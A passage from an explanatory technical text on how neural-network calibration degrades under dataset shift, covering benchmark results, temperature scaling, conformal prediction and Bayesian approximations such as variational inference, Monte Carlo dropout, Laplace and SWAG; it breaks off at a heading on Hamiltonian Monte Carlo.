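On MNIST, SVI had the lowest accuracy on the ordinary test digits. Once Ovadia and colleagues rotated or moved the digits far enough, it had the best Brier score by a wide margin, because it was confidently wrong much less often. On CIFAR-10 it did worse than the ensemble, with a median Brier score of 0.363 against 0.299. They could not get it to work well on ImageNet, and on the advertising data it did much worse than the plain network, with an NLL of 7.48 against the plain network's median of 0.79. They warn that the ranking on MNIST does not predict the ranking elsewhere.

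In the CIFAR-10 comparison, the gap between SVI and the plain network could also partly reflect changes to the network's design. Training SVI at all required removing one standard component of the network, changing its activation function and making only one layer in each block random.

Ensembles did best overall on the advertising data, but not on every measure. Their median Brier score was 0.366, against 0.385 for the plain network, but their median ECE was slightly worse, at 0.100 against 0.097. Dropout had the lowest median ECE, 0.085, and overtook the ensemble on the Brier score once more than 60% of the category values were random. Temperature scaling raised the plain network's median ECE to 0.113.

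About a quarter of the advertising examples are clicks, so a forecast of 25% for every example would score about 0.375 on this scale. At the median level of shift, the plain network did slightly worse than this constant forecast, which ignores the input.

Part of this failure comes from how the test changes the data. Suppose a category value marks a product that people often click on. The random replacement gives that value to some other examples too, which lowers the probability of a click given that value. The relationship between input and label has changed, so this isn't strictly covariate shift. Even a model that had learned the original relationship perfectly would be too confident.

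Ovadia and colleagues measured the entropy of models' predictions on inputs from new classes. Entropy is zero when a model puts all its probability on one class and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. On the letters of Not-MNIST, most methods had very low entropy and high confidence. For CIFAR-10 models shown house numbers, temperature scaling gave the highest entropy, and ensembles also had high entropy. Temperature scaling helped far less with text, hardly raising uncertainty on posts from the unfamiliar newsgroups. On the unrelated sentences, both last-layer methods made more confident errors than the plain network.

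A harder test used DNA sequences from ten known classes of bacteria mixed with sequences from 60 unknown classes. Even for the best method, fewer than 65% of predictions made with at least 0.9 confidence were correct.

### Why confidence stays high

Training adjusts a network's probabilities only on the training examples. If those are sharp photographs or digits, the loss contains no term for a blurred photograph or a letter, so the network's confidence on such inputs depends on how it extrapolates.

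Networks built from ReLU units, the commonest type in image models, extrapolate in a way that simple algebra can describe. A ReLU unit passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and is linear within each. Take any input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $t$. Beyond some point, $tx$ stays in one region for good, and the network's raw score for class $k$ there is

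$$s_k(tx) = a_k t + b_k,$$

where $a_k$ and $b_k$ are constants. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the ratio between the probabilities of two classes $i$ and $j$ becomes

$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = \exp\big((a_i - a_j)\,t + (b_i - b_j)\big).$$

If class $i$ has the largest slope $a_i$, this ratio grows without limit for every other class $j$, and the probability of class $i$ approaches 1. The only exception is an exact tie for the largest slope. With two classes whose slopes differ by 1 and whose constants are equal, confidence is 0.73 at $t = 1$, 0.993 at $t = 5$ and 0.99995 at $t = 10$. Dividing the scores by a fixed temperature of 2 lowers the confidence at $t = 10$ to 0.993, but confidence still approaches 1 as $t$ grows.

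Tran and colleagues illustrate the result with a map of a network's confidence over two-dimensional data. The network is uncertain along the boundary between the classes and confident almost everywhere else, even far from the training points. They contrast this with the ideal, in which uncertainty grows with distance from the data. They also show images that people can't recognise as anything but that a network classified with more than 99.5% confidence.

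The algebra doesn't fully explain the benchmark results. Pixel values have a maximum, so a blurred photograph never goes far along such a line. The argument doesn't fit the newsgroup model either, because that model is an LSTM, whose units have bounded outputs. The more general point still applies in all these cases, since the training loss doesn't reward caution on kinds of input that are missing from the training data. Tran and colleagues report that AugMix, a method that trains on mixtures of altered images, improves both accuracy and calibration under shift, which fits this account.

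### What artificial corruptions leave out

A corrupted test set contains the same photographs as the original, with the same objects in the same proportions. The corruption doesn't introduce new backgrounds, a different patient population or a different camera. It affects every picture to a known degree, while real shifts often come in unknown mixtures.

Results on artificial shifts may not carry over to real ones. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes often brought little or no robustness to natural ones. The study concerns robustness rather than calibration, but it gives a reason to test calibration on natural shifts too. Tran and colleagues recommend testing on a large collection of shifts, such as neighbouring video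 frames, objects in unusual poses and artistic renditions of familiar classes.

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models and tested calibration on eight tasks with realistic shifts, including mammograms from different scanners, tissue slides stained by a different procedure, and wildlife photographs from new places. As in the original Google benchmark, ensembles were among the most effective ways to improve calibration on shifted data, and they helped whichever correction the researchers combined them with. The researchers, at Imperial College London, had no part in the Google benchmark, so their result is independent evidence for this finding. Improving calibration under shift often made it worse on ordinary data, so testing on only one of the two can lead to choosing the wrong method.

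Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, repeated the ImageNet-C test with six networks, 19 types of corruption and the usual five strengths. As the corruption got stronger, ECE rose steadily for the three older designs, including a ResNet like the one in the original benchmark, but fell for the three newer ones, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT.

The newer networks started out underconfident, and corruption did not make them more cautious. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of clean images correctly, and its ECE of 0.094 came mostly from underconfidence. Suppose a network like this has an accuracy of 86% and an average confidence of 77%, and corruption lowers these to 70% and 67%. Confidence has fallen by less than accuracy, as in the older networks, but the gap has shrunk from 9 points to 3. Hekler and colleagues attribute their result to this rise in confidence relative to accuracy,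 which partly cancels the initial underconfidence.

The same split appeared on ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 new photographs collected using the original ImageNet procedure. ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer networks and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet misclassified them, the older networks' calibration became much worse, while the newer networks' ECE stayed fairly stable.

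These results show that the tutorial slide's claim, "Calibration gets worse under shift," is not true of every network, at least when calibration is measured by ECE. The claim that confidence does not fall as fast as accuracy is better supported, since Hekler and colleagues saw this tendency in all the designs, although it was small in the newer ones.

The newer networks' advantage also depended on the task. Hekler and colleagues adapted four designs, including ConvNeXt and BEiT, to classify skin lesions and applied 15 types of corruption to the test images. This time ECE rose along with the error rate for every design. They suggest that the advantage on ImageNet came from pretraining on huge collections of similar photographs rather than from the design, but they did not test these causes separately. A hospital with a few thousand scans of its own should therefore expect results closer to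 the original lesson that calibration degrades under shift.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested large pretrained models for satellite images under artificial cloud cover. At the third level of cloud, one model had an ECE of 0.400, and temperature scaling fitted on clean images left it at 0.403. Ensembles of small classifiers trained on the models' outputs helped but left a large error. A Gaussian process in place of these classifiers roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud at similar accuracy. Ovadia and colleagues also tried a Gaussian process, as the last layer of a CIFAR-10 network, but it did no better than their other last-layer methods. The difference may come from the pretrained models or the data, but these two experiments alone can't establish the cause.

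### Repeating the experiment as a student

Ovadia and colleagues published their code and their models' predictions, so others can recalculate calibration measures without training anything. They no longer maintain the code and direct users to Uncertainty Baselines, the library announced at the NeurIPS tutorial. According to the abstract of *Uncertainty Baselines*, the library grew to 19 methods across nine tasks, with at least five measures for each.

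Each experiment in the library has its own Python file containing the whole training and testing process. Tran and Nado explain that this repeats a lot of code but lets a newcomer copy one file and reproduce one result. It also lets a student see exactly what happened to the data. A companion to the library, Robustness Metrics, handles the measurement. Google Research's *robustness metrics* page lists accuracy on shifted images, the stability of predictions under small natural changes, and the quality of the probabilities. The companion includes ImageNet-C and ImageNet-V2 and accepts the outputs of any classifier.

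Uncertainty Baselines still receives changes, most recently on 2 February 2026, according to OpenTrain, a site that matches papers with their code. Ecosyste.ms listed 122 open issues for the project in spring 2025, so a student who runs into trouble may have to solve the problem alone. It is less clear how actively Google maintains Robustness Metrics.

Newer tutorials use TorchUncertainty, a library for PyTorch, which many students already know. *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) describes ready-made corrupted versions of MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, among others. Its main benchmarks cover ordinary test images and the detection of unfamiliar ones, but not the corrupted sets, so they give students no results on corrupted images to compare with their own. The library's *Uncertainty quantification in PyTorch* page listed version 0.10.1 in May 2026. It still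 describes the library as in early development and tells users to expect changes.

Franchi and Laurent (2024) taught *Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning*, a tutorial for the German research network Helmholtz AI, which included 20 minutes of practice with ensembles and 45 minutes with Bayesian networks, both in TorchUncertainty. They say in their slides that distribution shift needs its own measures, but the evaluation section covers only calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs, so a student who wants to see calibration degrade under shift needs an additional exercise.

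A student can run a small version of the benchmark with this library in a few steps. The student passes a network, a loss function and an optimiser to a training routine, which trains the network on clean CIFAR-10 images and reports accuracy, ECE, NLL and the Brier score. The student then tests the same network, without retraining, on the corrupted images at each corruption strength and plots accuracy and average confidence on one chart. The chart shows whether the network is too confident or, like ConvNeXt, not confident enough, which ECE alone can't show.

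The student can then train four more networks from different random starts and average the five sets of predictions. Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks give most of the benefit of a larger ensemble. Tran and Nado advise fixing the random seeds and saving the settings of each run, because otherwise a small difference between two methods may be due to chance. Using MNIST would be faster, but a student who ranked the methods on its rotated digits would probably put SVI first.

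## Corrections made after training: temperature scaling and conformal prediction

When a network's confidence doesn't match its accuracy, the easiest fix is to correct its outputs without changing its weights. Temperature scaling does this, and Tran and colleagues list it first among their simple baselines. Newer courses add conformal prediction, which turns the outputs into a set of possible labels. Both methods rely on held-out labeled examples, so they can fail when the data in use no longer resembles those examples.

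### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides each class's raw score $z_k$ by one positive number $T$ before the softmax step:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the network and freeze its weights.
2. Run it on held-out pictures and record the scores.
3. Find the $T$ that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL) on those pictures.
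4. Divide all later scores by this $T$.

Suppose a picture gets a score of 4 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "rabbit":

| Temperature | Cat | Dog | Rabbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T = 1$ (no correction) | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| $T = 2$ | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| $T = 5$ | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

The ranking of the classes is the same in every row, because dividing all the scores by the same positive number and then taking exponentials preserves their order. The network therefore gives the same labels, so its accuracy is unchanged. However, when there are three or more classes, the ranking of different pictures by confidence can change. For two pictures with scores of (2, 0, −10) and (3, 0, 0), the second has the higher confidence at $T = 1$, by 0.91 to 0.88, but the first has the higher confidence at $T = 3$, by 0.65 to 0.58.

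Temperature scaling works very well for how little computation it needs, provided the data resemble the held-out set. Guo and colleagues cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 0.165 to 0.013, and finding $T$ took a fraction of a second. They also tried replacing the single number with a full matrix, but this overfitted the held-out images and raised the ECE to 0.255. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still teaches temperature scaling as the simplest and most effective correction of its kind.

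### Why an old temperature fails on new data

Guo and colleagues state that they assume the training, validation and test data come from the same distribution. On the NeurIPS slide, Tran and colleagues reduce the problem to the words "Caveat: Dataset shift...". The calculation behind step 3 shows what goes wrong. At the best temperature, the derivative of the NLL is zero, which gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} z_{n,y_n} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\sum_k p_k(x_n)\,z_{n,k}.$$

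The left side is the average score of the correct class, and the right side is the average we would expect if the model's probabilities were correct. Fitting $T$ makes the two equal on the held-out pictures, but they may differ on other pictures.

Suppose every held-out picture gets the scores 4, 1 and 0, for classes that vary from picture to picture. The top class is correct for 74% of the pictures, the second for 16% and the third for 10%. Both sides of the equation are then about 3.1 at $T = 2$, so that is the best temperature. Now suppose the pictures are blurred, and the network produces the same scores but its top class is correct only half the time. If the other two classes are correct about as often as the last row of the table implies, the average score of the correct class falls to 2.3 and the best temperature is 5. A network that still uses $T = 2$ has a confidence of 0.74 and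 an accuracy of 0.50. Switching to $T = 5$ would fix this overconfidence but make the network underconfident by the same amount on sharp pictures.

A temperature fitted before a shift can still be better than no correction. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports that temperature scaling improved on the uncorrected model in many tests on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, although the error of every method, including the paper's own, rose with the strength of the corruption. In the earlier Google benchmark, temperature scaling also helped on corrupted images, but it did less well than ensembles.

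Temperature scaling can make newer networks less well calibrated on corrupted images. Hekler and colleagues found that it cut the ECE of ConvNeXt on clean ImageNet photographs from 0.094 to 0.016, but raised the ECE of EVA on corrupted photographs by 0.018 at corruption strength 4 and by 0.034 at strength 5. A likely reason is that the fitted temperature for these underconfident networks is below 1, which raises their confidence on all images and adds to the effect of the corruption.

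### Fitting the correction on corrupted images

If clean pictures give the wrong temperature $T$, engineers can fit it on deliberately damaged pictures. In *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020) added random noise to the held-out pictures at ten strengths, chosen so that accuracy fell in equal steps from its normal level to chance. They fitted $T$ on all these pictures together, then tested it on other changes, such as rotation, blur and fog. They also tried isotonic regression, which replaces $T$ with a step function that maps old confidence values to new ones.

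The table gives the average ECE on shifted test pictures for six of their eleven networks:

| Data and network | No correction | $T$ from clean pictures | $T$ from noisy pictures | Isotonic regression, noisy pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 0.323 | 0.158 | 0.053 | 0.049 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet121 | 0.206 | 0.151 | 0.135 | 0.088 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 0.130 | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.037 |
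| ImageNet, DenseNet169 | 0.117 | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.045 |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 0.057 | 0.045 | 0.093 | 0.029 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 0.063 | 0.143 | 0.099 | 0.046 |

Noisy pictures gave a better temperature than clean ones for nine of the eleven networks. The error doubled for VGG19 on ImageNet, although Tomani and colleagues, who reported that result, write that their approach outperformed the standard corrections for all architectures. On clean ImageNet pictures, the new temperature left the ECE about as high as with no correction. Isotonic regression avoided most of this problem, probably because a step function can fit both clean and damaged pictures better than one number can. Unlike temperature scaling, it can change the network's labels.

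Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, tried to match the temperature to the new data. They pixelated the held-out pictures at five strengths and fitted a separate temperature for each strength and for the clean set. They then calculated the network's average confidence on a batch of new, unlabelled pictures and used the temperature from the set with the closest average. A hundred new pictures were enough. On ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings of the ImageNet classes, the ECE was 0.223 with no correction, 0.161 with ordinary temperature scaling and 0.107 with the matched temperature. A single temperature fitted on all six sets together needs no new pictures, but it lowered the ECE only to 0.159.

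The matching works only if average confidence shows how far accuracy has fallen. In the blurred-picture example above, the scores did not change, so this method would keep $T = 2$. It also did not help on Office-Home, where networks trained on one style of image, such as clip art, classify another, such as photographs. The average ECE there was 0.143 with the matched temperature and 0.140 with no correction.

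In their study of realistic shifts, Roschewitz and colleagues added to the held-out set a small number of texture photographs that belong to none of the classes in the task. For single networks, this was the most effective way to improve calibration under shift, whichever correction they used. For ensembles, it worsened the trade-off between calibration on shifted and ordinary data. Correcting each network before averaging, without the texture photographs, worked better. Recent corrections designed for shift were not clearly better than the simpler ones.

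### Conformal prediction

Temperature scaling gives no guarantee, even on data from the original distribution. Conformal prediction gives one, but for a set of labels rather than a single probability. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the method for beginners. Bates also teaches the MIT course *Uncertainty Quantification with AI*, whose description doesn't mention Bayesian methods. The University of Jena places conformal prediction among the advanced topics, after the Bayesian chapter.

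The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs $n$ labelled calibration examples that the network did not train on. The user chooses an error rate $\alpha$. For example, $\alpha = 0.1$ gives sets that should contain the correct label 90% of the time.

1. For each calibration example, calculate a score $s_i = 1 - p(y_i \mid x_i)$, where $p(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the network's probability for the correct label. A high score means that the network was badly wrong.
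2. Sort the scores and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest. The brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold $\hat{q}$.
3. For a new picture $x$, give every label that the network considers probable enough:

$$C(x) = \{\,y : 1 - p(y \mid x) \le \hat{q}\,\}$$

The set then satisfies

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1},$$

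where the upper limit assumes that no two scores are equal. The probability in the middle is the coverage.

For example, a network might give the correct labels of ten calibration pictures probabilities of 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.74, 0.65, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.10. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the threshold is the score at position $\lceil 11 \times 0.8 \rceil = 9$ from the smallest, which is $1 - 0.30 = 0.70$. The set therefore includes every label with a probability of at least 0.30. A picture with probabilities of 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10 for cat, dog and rabbit gets the set {cat}, and one with 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15 gets {cat, dog}.

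The proof is a counting argument. If the new picture comes from the same source as the other ten, its score is equally likely to take any of the eleven positions in the combined order. The set contains the correct label when its score is among the lowest nine, which has a probability of 9/11, or 82%. Without the finite-sample correction, which is the $+1$ in the formula, the threshold would be the eighth score and the coverage only 8/11, or 73%.

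The coverage guarantee holds even if the network is poor. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even random scores would give valid coverage, but the prediction sets would be too large to be useful. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so coverage varies from one set to another, typically by about 11 percentage points with ten pictures and less than 2 with 500.

The coverage guarantee of conformal prediction is also an average over inputs. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) tested the standard method on a mixture of 90% ordinary and 10% corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures. Coverage reached 90% overall, but was lower than that on the pictures where the network was least reliable. A hospital that checks only overall coverage could miss such a failure.

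### How shift breaks the guarantee

Counting positions this way assumes exchangeability, meaning that every order of the calibration examples and the new one is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. If the new pictures are blurred, their scores are more likely to fall at the high end. In the example, if the network gives the correct label a probability below 0.30 on 40% of blurred pictures, coverage on blurred pictures is 60%, however many clean pictures the engineer used for calibration.

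*Predicted Class Correction* (2026) measured this on ImageNet-C with thresholds set on clean photographs. Coverage was 84% under a medium change of brightness but only 5% under the strongest change of contrast. Under that contrast change, 76% of the sets were empty because no class had a high enough probability. An empty set can serve as a warning, but nearly four in five of the non-empty sets left out the correct label.

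Label shift also breaks the guarantee, as *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) showed by changing only the class frequencies in a test set. Suppose the prediction sets contain the correct label for 95% of healthy patients and 70% of ill ones. If 80% of patients are healthy, overall coverage is 90%. If only half are healthy, it is 82.5%. Calibrating each class separately solves this problem, because label shift does not change the appearance of each class, so coverage within each class stays the same. At a target of 90%, each class needs at least nine calibration examples for its threshold to be finite.

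### Repairing the guarantee

For covariate shift, Angelopoulos and Bates describe a repair that gives more weight to the calibration examples most typical of the new data. The weight is the likelihood ratio

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{cal}}(x)},$$

which says how much more common an input has become since calibration. They give the example of a model for brain and body scans, calibrated on equal numbers of infants and adults but used on 5% infants and 95% adults. If scans within each age group look the same as before, each infant has a weight of $0.05/0.5 = 0.1$ and each adult a weight of $0.95/0.5 = 1.9$. Each calibration example $i$ then counts for a share

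$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_j w(x_j) + w(x)}$$

of the total, where $x$ is the new scan. The threshold is the score at which the running total of these shares, from the smallest score upwards, reaches $1-\alpha$.

With exact weights, this restores the guarantee of at least $1-\alpha$ coverage, but the uneven weights make the threshold less precise. A hundred scans, half of them from infants, are equivalent to only about 55 equally weighted ones by the usual formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$.

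The repair requires the ratio and an unchanged relation from input to label. The ratio is easy to find for age groups but not for whole images. Clean images rarely look like heavily blurred ones, so a clean calibration set may contain no images to give more weight to. If the new image's share of the total weight exceeds $\alpha$, the running total over the calibration images never reaches $1-\alpha$, and the prediction set must include every label. Estimating the ratio from unlabelled images can also fail badly. Salvador and colleagues tested two versions of temperature scaling that use estimated ratios. On ImageNet-Sketch, these versions had ECEs of 0.388 and 0.522, far worse than with no correction.

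Researchers have tried to avoid estimating this ratio. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses unlabelled test data to learn the weights, but its ImageNet-C experiments ran 1,000 optimisation steps for corruption of strength 1 and 5,000 for strength 5. A user who doesn't know the strength of the shift would have to guess the number of steps. Another approach assumes a limit on how far the data can move and raises the threshold to cover the worst case within it. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) found that such methods kept higher coverage than the standard one under noise, blur and fog, but that a strong enough corruption exceeded any fixed limit. A higher limit makes the sets larger. The method in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*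 (2026) also needed very large sets to reach its 90% target on artistic renditions of ImageNet classes.

When correct answers arrive soon after the predictions, engineers can keep updating the threshold. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest calculating it from the most recent $K$ scores alone, or multiplying the weight of each score by 0.99 with every new example. The second option is worth about 200 equally weighted examples. They give a lower limit on the coverage:

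$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha - 2\sum_i \tilde{w}_i\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $\tilde{w}_i$ is the share of the total weight on example $i$, and $\epsilon_i$ measures, from 0 to 1, how far the distribution has moved since that example. If every example in use has an $\epsilon_i$ of 0.02, coverage can fall by at most 4 percentage points.

In their demonstration, a model predicted temperatures around the world, and the data jumped to a period outside the model's training data. With a window of recent scores, coverage recovered quickly after the jump. The version that used all past scores did worse. Nobody could measure $\epsilon_i$ for the weather, so this is an experimental result without a guarantee. A shorter window adapts faster but gives a less stable threshold.

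A hospital may wait weeks for a biopsy result, whereas a weather service learns the true temperature within hours. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* recommends collecting a new calibration set for each setting. With 99 labelled scans from the new hospital, coverage is again guaranteed to be between 90% and 91% on average, as long as the hospital's patients and scanners stay the same.

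## Bayesian approximations and where they fail under shift

Temperature scaling and conformal prediction adjust the outputs of one network. Gal, Wilson and Hauberg teach Bayesian methods, which average the predictions of many networks that fit the training data. In theory, this should lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Nobody can calculate the average exactly for a network of useful size, so the courses teach approximations.

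### From one setting of the weights to all of them

Bayesian training starts with a prior, $p(w)$, which describes how plausible each setting of the weights $w$ is before training. The usual choice is a Gaussian centred on zero. The likelihood, $p(D \mid w)$, is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the labels in the training data $D$. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

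$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

The prediction for a new input $x$ is an average over the posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, w_s)$$

The sum on the right uses $S$ weight settings sampled from the posterior. Suppose the network that relies on ears and the one that relies on furniture have equal posterior probability. For the cat in the field, they give "cat" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.15. The averaged prediction is 0.55, which is less confident than either network's prediction because the two disagree.

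In one of his 2019 summer-school lectures, Gal starts with a case that he can solve exactly. The model predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of features $\phi(x)$. With noise variance $\sigma^2$ and prior variance $s^2$, the variance of the prediction is

$$\sigma^2 + \phi(x)^\top \Sigma\, \phi(x), \qquad \Sigma = \Big(\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}\Phi^\top\Phi + \tfrac{1}{s^2} I\Big)^{-1},$$

where each row of $\Phi$ holds the features of one training input. The first term is data uncertainty and the second is model uncertainty. Take a single feature that equals 1 in all 99 training examples, with $\sigma = s = 1$. The variance of its weight falls from 1 to $1/(99+1) = 0.01$. Model uncertainty then adds 0.01 to the variance of a prediction at $\phi(x) = 1$, but 4 at $\phi(x) = 20$. This growth far from the data is what people hope to get from a Bayesian neural network.

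The exact solution requires inverting a matrix with a row for every feature, and it fails for classification, where the posterior is no longer Gaussian. The courses teach five main ways around this:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational inference | A network, a prior and a family of simple distributions | A mean and a spread for every weight | Twice as many parameters |
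| Monte Carlo dropout | A network trained with dropout | Predictions from many randomly thinned copies | Perhaps 20 to 100 passes per input |
| Laplace approximation | A network that is already trained | A Gaussian around its weights | A matrix with an entry for every pair of weights |
| SWAG | Weights saved late in an ordinary training run | A Gaussian fitted to those weights | Some storage and several passes per input |
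| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | A network, a prior and the full training set at every step | Samples that approach the exact posterior | Tens of thousands of gradient calculations per sample |

### Variational inference

Variational inference approximates the posterior with a simple distribution $q(w)$. In the most common version, every weight has its own independent Gaussian with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma_w$.

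"Close" needs a definition. Gal asks his students to choose a substitute for a posterior $N(0, 1)$, where the second number is the variance. $N(1, 1)$ is clearly better than $N(10, 1)$, but the choice between $N(10, 1)$ and $N(0, 10)$ is less obvious. Choosing whichever predicts the training data best would not work, because it would always favour the best-fitting weights with no spread at all. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

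$$\text{KL}(q, p) = \int q(w) \log \frac{q(w)}{p(w)}\,dw$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same. It is 0.5 for $N(1, 1)$, about 3.3 for $N(0, 10)$ and 50 for $N(10, 1)$.

Nobody knows the posterior, so nobody can calculate this divergence from it directly. But minimising it is equivalent to maximising the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which contains only known quantities:

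$$\text{ELBO}(q) = \int q(w) \log p(D \mid w)\,dw \;-\; \text{KL}\big(q(w),\, p(w)\big)$$

The first term measures how well networks sampled from $q$ explain the training labels. Optimizing it alone would concentrate $q$ on the single best-fitting setting of the weights. The second term penalizes $q$ for moving away from the prior, and without the first term, $q$ would simply equal the prior.

Training is much like that of an ordinary network. At each step, the program draws random noise $\varepsilon$ for every weight, sets $w = m + \sigma_w\varepsilon$, runs a batch of examples and adjusts $m$ and $\sigma_w$ by gradient descent on the negative ELBO. Writing $w$ this way lets the program compute the gradient with respect to $m$. Gal's example is the average of $w + w^2$, whose derivative with respect to $m$ is $1 + 2m$. If the program treats the sampled $w$ as a plain number, the expression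 no longer contains $m$ and the derivative is zero. With $w = m + \sigma_w\varepsilon$, the derivative is $1 + 2m + 2\sigma_w\varepsilon$, which equals $1 + 2m$ on average.

The doubled parameter count matters because engineers often use the largest network that fits on their hardware. Gal points out that they would have to halve its size.

Independent Gaussians also cannot represent dependence between weights, and minimising the KL divergence favours covering one good solution over several. Suppose a weight's posterior has two equal peaks, at −10 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. A Gaussian that matches one peak has a divergence of 0.69, while a wide Gaussian with the posterior's mean and variance has a divergence of about 18. Variational inference can therefore keep the ear-based network and discard the furniture-based one, as ordinary training does.

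### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout, the random switching-off of units, is usually a way to prevent overfitting during training. Gal argues that a network trained this way is already doing approximate Bayesian inference:

1. Setting a unit to zero has the same effect as setting the weights attached to it to zero. In symbols, $(x\varepsilon)M = x(\varepsilon M)$, where $M$ is a layer's weight matrix and $\varepsilon$ is a diagonal matrix of random zeros and ones. Every pass through the network therefore uses a random weight matrix $\varepsilon M$.
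2. The distribution of these random matrices can serve as $q$ in variational inference.
3. For a network with two weight matrices that predicts a quantity, maximising the ELBO then means minimising

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \|y_n - \hat{y}_n\|^2 + \lambda_1\|M_1\|^2 + \lambda_2\|M_2\|^2, \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{\sigma^2(1-p_i)}{s^2 N},$$

where $\hat{y}_n$ is the output of a pass with dropout on and $p_i$ is the dropout rate. This is the ordinary dropout loss with a penalty on large weights.

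Engineers normally switch dropout off at test time, but Gal leaves it on and runs the same input many times. The average output is the prediction, and the variance of the outputs plus the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is the uncertainty. If four passes give 2, 4, 3 and 3, the prediction is 3 and the passes contribute a variance of 0.5. The method is popular partly because it needs no new training code or extra parameters.

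The weakness of Monte Carlo dropout is that the dropout rate $p$ largely determines the uncertainty. For a single weight $m$ and input $x$, the output is either $mx$ or zero, so its variance is $p(1-p)m^2x^2$, which does not include the number of training examples. With a fixed rate, more data will not make the network more certain unless it also changes the weight. Gal therefore tells students to tune $p$ as part of the approximation, using either the ELBO or the likelihood of held-out data.

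The derivation also has a gap, because the KL term is undefined for dropout, as Maddox notes in *Bayesian Neural Networks*, a tutorial on the same approximations. Dropout gives a positive probability to a weight of exactly zero, but a Gaussian prior gives none to any single value, so the ratio in the KL formula has no finite value. Maddox writes that the method minimises a "quasi-KL divergence" instead. This weakens the claim that dropout is approximate Bayesian inference, though dropout may still give useful uncertainty estimates.

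### The Laplace approximation and SWAG

The Laplace approximation starts from a finished network. Let $U(w) = -\log p(D \mid w) - \log p(w)$ be the training loss, including the penalty from the prior, and let $w^*$ be the weights at its minimum. Near the minimum, the loss is approximately

$$U(w) \approx U(w^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w - w^*)^\top H\,(w - w^*),$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature of the loss. Since the posterior is proportional to $\exp(-U(w))$, this gives a Gaussian with mean $w^*$ and covariance $H^{-1}$. If the loss rises steeply when a weight changes, the data determine that weight well. A curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, and a curvature of 1 gives a standard deviation of 1.

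Hauberg, in *Bayesian deep learning, at DTU PhD school*, describes the method in two steps: minimise the usual loss, then use its Hessian as the inverse covariance of a Gaussian. The Hessian of a network with a million weights has a trillion entries, so users simplify the matrix or apply the method only to the last layer. Maddox adds that the Gaussian covers only one peak of the posterior.

Maddox, Wilson, Izmailov and others developed SWAG (stochastic weight averaging Gaussian), which approximates the posterior without using the Hessian. The user trains a network normally for about three quarters of the run, then saves the weights repeatedly as training continues and fits a Gaussian to them. At test time, the user samples several networks from this Gaussian and averages their predictions.

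SWAG relies on the noise in stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training procedure, to move the weights around a good solution in roughly the shape of the posterior. Maddox cites a proof that this happens under certain assumptions, but concedes that they don't quite hold for deep networks. The spread of the weights also depends on the learning rate, so changing the training settings can change the reported uncertainty even if the data stay the same. Like Laplace, SWAG approximates the posterior only around a single solution.

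### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

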